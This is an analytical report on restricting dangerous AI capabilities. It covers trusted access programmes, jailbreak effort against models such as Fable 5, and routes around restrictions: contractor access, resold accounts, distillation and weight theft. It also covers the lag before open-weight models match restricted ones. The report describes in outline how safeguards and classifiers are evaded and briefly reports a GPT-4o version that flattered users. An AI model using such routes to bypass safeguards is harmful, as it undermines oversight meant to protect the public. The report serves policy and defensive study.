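*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a system which considers only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Existing safeguards can only infer the context of a request from what the user writes, which may be false. A developer cannot refuse every ordinary technical question that might be part of a dangerous project, because that would make the model much less useful to students and scientists.

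Wybitul proposes checking the user's authorisation as well as the content. A classifier would assign the model's answer to a category, such as advanced virology, and the system would check whether the user had the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would require none. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, users would need to prove that they belonged to a suitable institution, using an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. Companies that already verify identities could do these checks.

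If an answer clearly belonged to a restricted category, an unverified user would get a refusal explaining which verification they needed. In borderline cases, the model would answer, but the system would log the exchange for later review. Clearly harmful requests would remain off limits to everyone.

The classifier in this scheme has to be able to interpret whatever the main model can. Developers often prefer a small, fast classifier, and an attacker may be able to write in a code that the main model can decode but the classifier can't. Wybitul suggests avoiding this problem by training the main model to keep its specialist knowledge of a field in a small separate module. The system would check the user's authorisation whenever the model activated that module. The underlying training method, gradient routing, has had promising results in smaller models, but Wybitul's version for large ones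 is still theoretical.

Checking authorisation would make it much harder for a lone novice to pose as a virologist. It would do less to stop a real virologist with bad intentions, because an employer can confirm someone's job without knowing what they plan to do. It would also exclude some honest people, such as independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul accepts that the scheme raises problems of privacy and unequal access, and leaves open which credentials and categories would work best.

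### Trusted access programmes

Developers already run a simpler version of this scheme through trusted access programmes, each usually covering one field, such as cybersecurity or biology.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that defend critical software infrastructure access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that limit Fable 5. Access to Mythos models began in April 2026 with a small group of partners and later expanded to several hundred infrastructure-focused organisations around the world, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic adds partners periodically and consults the US government about expansion. After a government directive interrupted access in June 2026, US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's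 *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Anthropic has other, less exclusive programmes. For security work that could also help an attacker, it directs people to its Cyber Verification Program, which offers access to Opus 4.8. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves cyber defenders, many of whom had complained that leading models refused too many of their requests. In August 2026, OpenAI responded with a less restricted model and two tiers of access, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which lets them use general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6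 Sol to look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware, respond to attacks and check that fixes work.

Daybreak Blue removes the cyber filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse some requests that would be especially useful to attackers, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives vetted users models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. They may use these models for more advanced authorised work, such as confirming that a flaw can be exploited.

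OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how the company vets individuals and organisations that want access. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and supply information that helps OpenAI verify them. Approval is not automatic. Organisations should keep the approved workspace for internal security work and may not use it to power products for customers or give third parties access. These rules limit how many people can use the model, but OpenAI still relies on each organisation to control its own staff and accounts.

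Some Daybreak partners use OpenAI's models in security products. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, CrowdStrike uses them to assess risks in cloud systems, and Cisco is testing both tiers in tools that scan for hidden threats in software components for AI agents. Such products can extend the benefits of a restricted model to customers who have no direct access to it, but they also create more places where unauthorized users could gain access.

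OpenAI takes the same approach to biology, reserving its most sensitive capabilities for trusted users. It offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, through trusted access.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute's experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. They got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later model took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

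Safeguards were much weaker outside biology. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful topics (Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). Some developers add monitoring that covers only particular kinds of misuse, and they can block a subject more strictly when few honest users need help with it. Safeguards also varied between companies, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

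More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public contest, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

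Cyber safeguards have improved since then, but the evidence is mixed. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

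The most detailed public results, which Anthropic published in June 2026, are for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Several of the testers attacked Opus 4.8 running very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, initial work | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AISI, further work | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a malicious task, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
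| Public contest | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a security company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier method, then about five days on another | One Firefox attack and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
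| 10a Labs, a security company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude that did not refuse harmful requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task, and it could start again when the safeguards blocked it and split the task into smaller parts. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Even an older model could usually do these tasks, so Fable 5's low figure reflects its safeguards, not a lack of ability.

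These results are good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than earlier Claude models, but weaker evidence about how long it would withstand a determined attacker. Participants in the contests could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. UK AISI made more progress in a few days than participants in the public contest made in about 1,000 hours, which suggests attackers' skill matters more than the total time they spend. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was still modifying its attack and thought the changes might enable it to complete long tasks.

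Whether UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Its method worked on single questions in several areas of hacking, but not reliably on the long tasks that matter most for a real attack. Three weeks later, Anthropic still said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The proposed severity scale is meant partly to provide a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

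Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. On the RAND scale described earlier, even a single professional hacker may spend several weeks on an operation, so a few days of work would not deter a skilled and committed attacker. The safeguards would probably stop most novices, unless someone shared a working method with them.

The attacker also has to finish using the jailbreak before the developer detects and fixes it. By the end of June 2026, less than three weeks after the government's directive, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

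## How do excluded people get in?

People whom a developer has excluded can sometimes get around the restriction without a jailbreak. They can use a vetted customer's access, buy an account in another name, train their own model on the restricted model's answers, or copy its weights. A hobbyist can manage some of these, while others take the resources of a large company or a state. The developer can end some leaks by closing an account, but others are permanent.

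### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Anthropic kept the model from the public because, in testing, it had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and written working attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations had access.

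Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models.

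*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group still had to find the model, so it guessed the online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Some of what the group knew about Anthropic's practices came from an earlier breach, in which other hackers took data from Mercor, an AI training start-up. It isn't clear how much the guess would have achieved without the member's access.

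The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and described its motive as curiosity. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a critical commentary, says the group also regularly used other unreleased Claude models. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the group had the model before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

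Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The contractor's role, the guessed location, the Mercor connection and the group's harmless intentions come from Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic did not confirm them. If Bloomberg was right that the access was still working after two weeks, Anthropic's monitoring had failed as well as its entry controls.

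David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each vetted user had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing their access in a given year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 39% with 5,000 users and over 99% with 50,000. Anthropic's later expansion of the programme helps more defenders but also creates more potential leaks.

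Lindner then concluded that China must already have the model. That is a guess, although a reasonable one to plan for. The incident shows that getting in was easy, but it doesn't show who else got in. Daring Fireball argued that either Anthropic had made a colossal mistake with a dangerous model or the model was never as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. It is also possible that the model was dangerous but this leak did little damage, because the people who got in acted out of curiosity and never had the weights.

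A malicious group with a contact at a contractor could have used the same route without much money or unusual skill. Developers can make this harder by tying each vetted account to a named person and an approved device, so someone who finds the model's location still can't use it. They can also hold contractors to the same security rules as their own staff, and investigate when an account uses a model its owner has no reason to use.

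### Resold and stolen accounts

Most people who want to use a hosted model under someone else's name can buy access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how proxy services get around this restriction. A proxy opens accounts elsewhere and forwards its customers' requests through them, so the developer sees only the proxy. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it.

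A whole trade supplies these services. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms that open accounts in bulk, businesses that provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. Some methods may be legal, such as splitting a subscription between several people or reselling an unused allowance. Others depend on stolen credit cards.

Companies and attackers both buy from this market. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted remark doesn't separate the effects of open models and resellers, so it doesn't show how many attackers would be stopped if the resellers disappeared.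 Some would presumably switch to an open model.

Others steal access by copying a customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to the developer. Anyone who has the key can send requests at the customer's expense. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims. According to Anthropic, such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

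Resale and theft get around checks on who and where a user is, but they don't switch off the classifiers. Someone who buys a resold Fable 5 account meets the same filters as any other member of the public. The buyer gains anonymity and a replacement when the developer closes the account. Replacement accounts weaken OpenAI's argument, described earlier, that bans would hinder an attacker who needs many answers. A dangerous project is also harder to spot when its questions come from several accounts. A resold or stolen trusted access account would be worse, because the developer has relaxed some of the filters on it.

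Developers can make resale more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions with far more use than one customer could plausibly need. They also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since a network that spreads its requests over many providers may look unremarkable to each. None of this will end the trade, but higher prices and frequent interruptions could deter casual buyers.

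### Distillation

To distil a competitor's hosted model, a company sends it a great many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The most valuable material is the reasoning that the stronger model writes before it answers, because the weaker model can learn the intermediate steps from it. Developers therefore often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, and distillers try to extract it.

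The stronger model can also help train the weaker one through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The stronger model can write tens of thousands of practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Individual prompts like these look harmless. A request for careful data analysis, for example, becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

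Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an increase in such attempts in late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was in progress, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

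Later figures were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts from Anthropic's September report. The counts cover different periods, so it is easier to compare daily averages calculated from the published totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
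| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators in June that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. The September total is more than five times as high for a period only a month later. Either the campaign grew enormously in July or Anthropic's first count missed most of it.

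These accusations come from a competitor, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The US agencies named six Chinese companies and concluded that the Chinese government probably knew. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

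How much the copying contributed to any particular model is more doubtful. In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers saw no evidence for this and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had been public for only about six weeks, so its answers could presumably have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

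The agencies' September advisory repeated the claim about Fable 5 and also described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Its dating is careless, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September 2026.

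Anthropic has published a measurement of how much ability distillation transfers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's October results, gives the scores of models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while the one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore increased failures by almost half, but the model still solved most of the problems. Without its score before training, we can't tell how much of that ability came from Claude.

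A programming score is also weak evidence of ability with weapons or hacking. A distiller can't train on a dangerous answer that a classifier blocks, but general skill at finding faults in software may still transfer and help in an attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. According to Ruberry, Anthropic also warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Even if both claims are true, Zhipu may have developed much of that ability itself. Either way, GLM-5.3 does not come with Claude's safeguards, and Zhipu decides what, if anything, replaces them.

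Distillation on this scale takes a company with plenty of chips, skilled engineers and a budget for millions of requests. Ordinary criminals can't do it, but they can benefit if the company publishes the resulting weights.

Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers obtained from its models by about 90% to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Editing a conversation's history had let distillers try repeatedly to extract hidden reasoning, so new API accounts can no longer do this with some of the latest models. A two-stage classifier also blocks requests designed to reveal that reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic now charges for some of the requests it blocks. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first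 attempt.

The defences are an improvement, but Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. It also admits that distillers may move to other companies' less protected models. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so a company under more financial pressure might not do the same. Some honest developers had to rewrite software, though the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could ruin the distillers' training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

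### Stolen weights

The best-known leak of weights followed Meta's announcement of LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people were soon running the smaller models on their laptops. Meta had already given the files to people it could not control, so no one had to break in. The episode is evidence of how quickly weights spread, but not of how much harm they do, because LLaMA had little dangerous ability and Meta published its successor openly that July.

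If a developer keeps the weights to itself, a thief has to attack the company or recruit someone inside it. The RAND report identified 38 distinct ways to do this, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. The RAND report also defined five security levels, which roughly match the five grades of attack in the table near the start of this report. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, associates level 3 with criminal syndicates and insiders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that a company at level 5 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable states.

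According to the FAR.AI talk, companies don't publicly state which level they meet, and researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. Some companies instead describe the attackers they aim to stop. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections called ASL-3 in May 2025, it said they mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers, which suggests it was aiming for about level 3. One of these protections limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives security staff time to notice.

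Independent assessors have found little that would let outsiders judge such claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% for measures that reduce risk, which include protection against theft. Companies often promised to develop protections without specifying them, or reserved the right to act "as appropriate". A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score only 54%.

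Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises, so a company could score badly and still have excellent security, or score well and have poor security. The scores do show that customers and regulators can't rely on the policies to judge how secure a company is. Even the developer might not know that its security had failed, because a thief can copy a model's weights without altering the original. SecurityWeek points out that someone could steal and misuse the weights without anyone being aware. No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but this is only weak evidence that none had taken place.

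Developers can make theft harder by keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people handle them and requiring two employees to approve access. Know-how is harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal it, some of which require only a glance at a colleague's screen.

### Which leaks can a developer close?

Of these routes, only stealing the weights from a very well-defended company is likely to require a state's resources. Even then, an insider with access to the weights could make those resources unnecessary.

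| Route | What it takes | What the outsider gets | What the developer can do on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted user's access | A contact inside a partner or contractor | Use of the restricted model | Cut off access |
| Resold or stolen account | A purchase or a stolen key | Usually the public model with its safeguards | Close the account, though a reseller may open another |
| Distillation | A company that can train large models | A new model with some of the same abilities | Block further copying, but not recall the new model |
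| Stolen weights | An insider or a skilled team, or a state if security is very strong | The whole model, without safeguards | Prevent another theft, but not recall the copy |

A developer can close most of the easiest routes, because someone who borrows or buys access still depends on the developer's computers. This is a considerable advantage of hosting. If Meta had hosted LLaMA, it could have stopped a researcher from sharing access by closing the account. Distillation begins with ordinary purchases of access, which the developer can stop, but the rival keeps everything it has already collected.

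How much an excluded person gains from access depends on how soon the developer notices. They keep what they learned even after the developer closes their account. With two weeks' access to Mythos Preview, a criminal group could have collected unknown software flaws and kept exploiting them until someone else discovered and fixed them.

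## What is a restriction worth once a similar model can be downloaded?

A restriction on a hosted model does little to reduce risk if an open-weight model has the same abilities. Someone who can't get past Fable 5's classifiers or into a trusted access programme can use the open-weight model instead. Much of a restriction's value therefore depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted model and in an open-weight one. For hacking, the lag in 2026 was about four to seven months.

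### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights defeats monitoring, classifiers and bans, because all three depend on users' requests passing through the developer's computers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes this loss of control as permanent.

The developer also can no longer recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't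 have made anyone switch to it.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain when the weights are published, but they are usually shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leave the abilities intact. A model trained to refuse questions about a dangerous subject generally still contains the knowledge, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to add it.

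According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The largest models are difficult to run. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A lone novice can't run such a model at home but can pay to use it through a company that hosts it, and a well-funded group could rent the hardware.

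### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate the lag, UK AISI tests a new open-weight model, finds hosted models that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. Its July comparison used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

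The institute also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. On a range called The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and the institute estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest hosted model | Lag |
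|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months fits the results of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, better than it fits DeepSeek's. In UK AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The apparent narrowing is based on only a few models. The institute also treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks and because a model with the hacking skill for the next step may still stall on a range because of poor long-term planning.

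The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's run was cheaper partly because the model was a less capable attacker. But even on narrow tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. An attacker with little money could afford many more attempts with the open-weight model.

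Safeguards barely affected the open-weight models' results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when the testers asked again. The true lag may be slightly shorter than the institute measured, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

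UK AISI added that it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two hosted models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured.

### Kimi K3 falls short

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI in July, when Moonshot was hosting the model but had not yet published the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models had done so in six and seven.

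K3 was further behind at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). At the hardest level, the exploit has to let the attacker run code of their choice on the target. K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the top US models did it for 20 on average.

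These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. The evaluators had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison shows the capabilities that the restrictions were blocking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The restrictions may even have lengthened the lag. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 partly by distillation, the answers Moonshot collected would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked most of it. Any such effect was brief.

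### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026, three months after K3, and published the weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, so Moonshot did not have to build a new model from scratch.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of both models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes the design and the scores.

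| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with a deliberately vulnerable website to attack | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
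| Zero Energy | A network with no known way to break in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

The institute ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so the institute did not have to jailbreak or alter it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, one success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, which is still within a hobbyist's budget.

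Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%. The models' similar average progress is some further evidence that they are comparable. As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and both versions of Doing Life contained a route the designers had planted. None of the networks used cloud services, though many real companies do.

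UK AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on writing exploits, where K3 had been weakest, but Moonshot's own figures suggest a large improvement. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

K3.1 Pro had caught up with the best hosted models of June, but by December there were better ones. Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed Zero Energy. Restrictions on those two models therefore still withheld an ability that K3.1 Pro lacked.

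### How long was the window?

An adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Its length here depends on which dates are used.

| Counting from | To K3.1 Pro's launch (23 October) | To Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (7 April) | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

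UK AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 and estimates that the lag has stayed about the same since July. The launch date matters most for an attacker willing to use Moonshot's service, where the model apparently refuses very little, while the publication date matters more for one who wants to avoid monitoring or alter the model.

There is a good case for counting the window from April. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so most of the ability that Anthropic was restricting in June already existed in April. Counted from then, the window lasted nearly seven months, although only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to prepare.

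Even if the lag between hosted and open-weight models stays steady, the models people can download become increasingly dangerous. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match the hosted models of December 2026 at some point in 2027. The lag could change, depending partly on distillation and on Chinese developers' supply of chips.

A restriction on any one capability therefore works only for a limited time. Since November, denying someone access to Mythos 5 for an attack like Doing Life has achieved little if they can run or rent K3.1 Pro. As long as hosted models keep improving, restricting the newest ones can still keep many attackers several months behind. This helps organisations that can strengthen their defences in that time. It does much less for a hospital or small firm that leaves old software unpatched for years, because an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into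 its systems.

These measurements do not apply to biology, and UK AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other capabilities. A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely by computer, whereas a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory work. Hacking ability is also closely tied to programming, which nearly every developer wants to improve. Much specialised biology, by contrast, can be left out without harming the rest of the model. These differences could make the lag in biology longer, but it would have to be tested separately. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind in general capability, but those estimates don't establish the lag in biology.

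### Do open-weight models refuse to help terrorists?

Some open-weight models refuse dangerous requests even though nobody is monitoring them. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, ran a pilot to measure how often this happens. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each test was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

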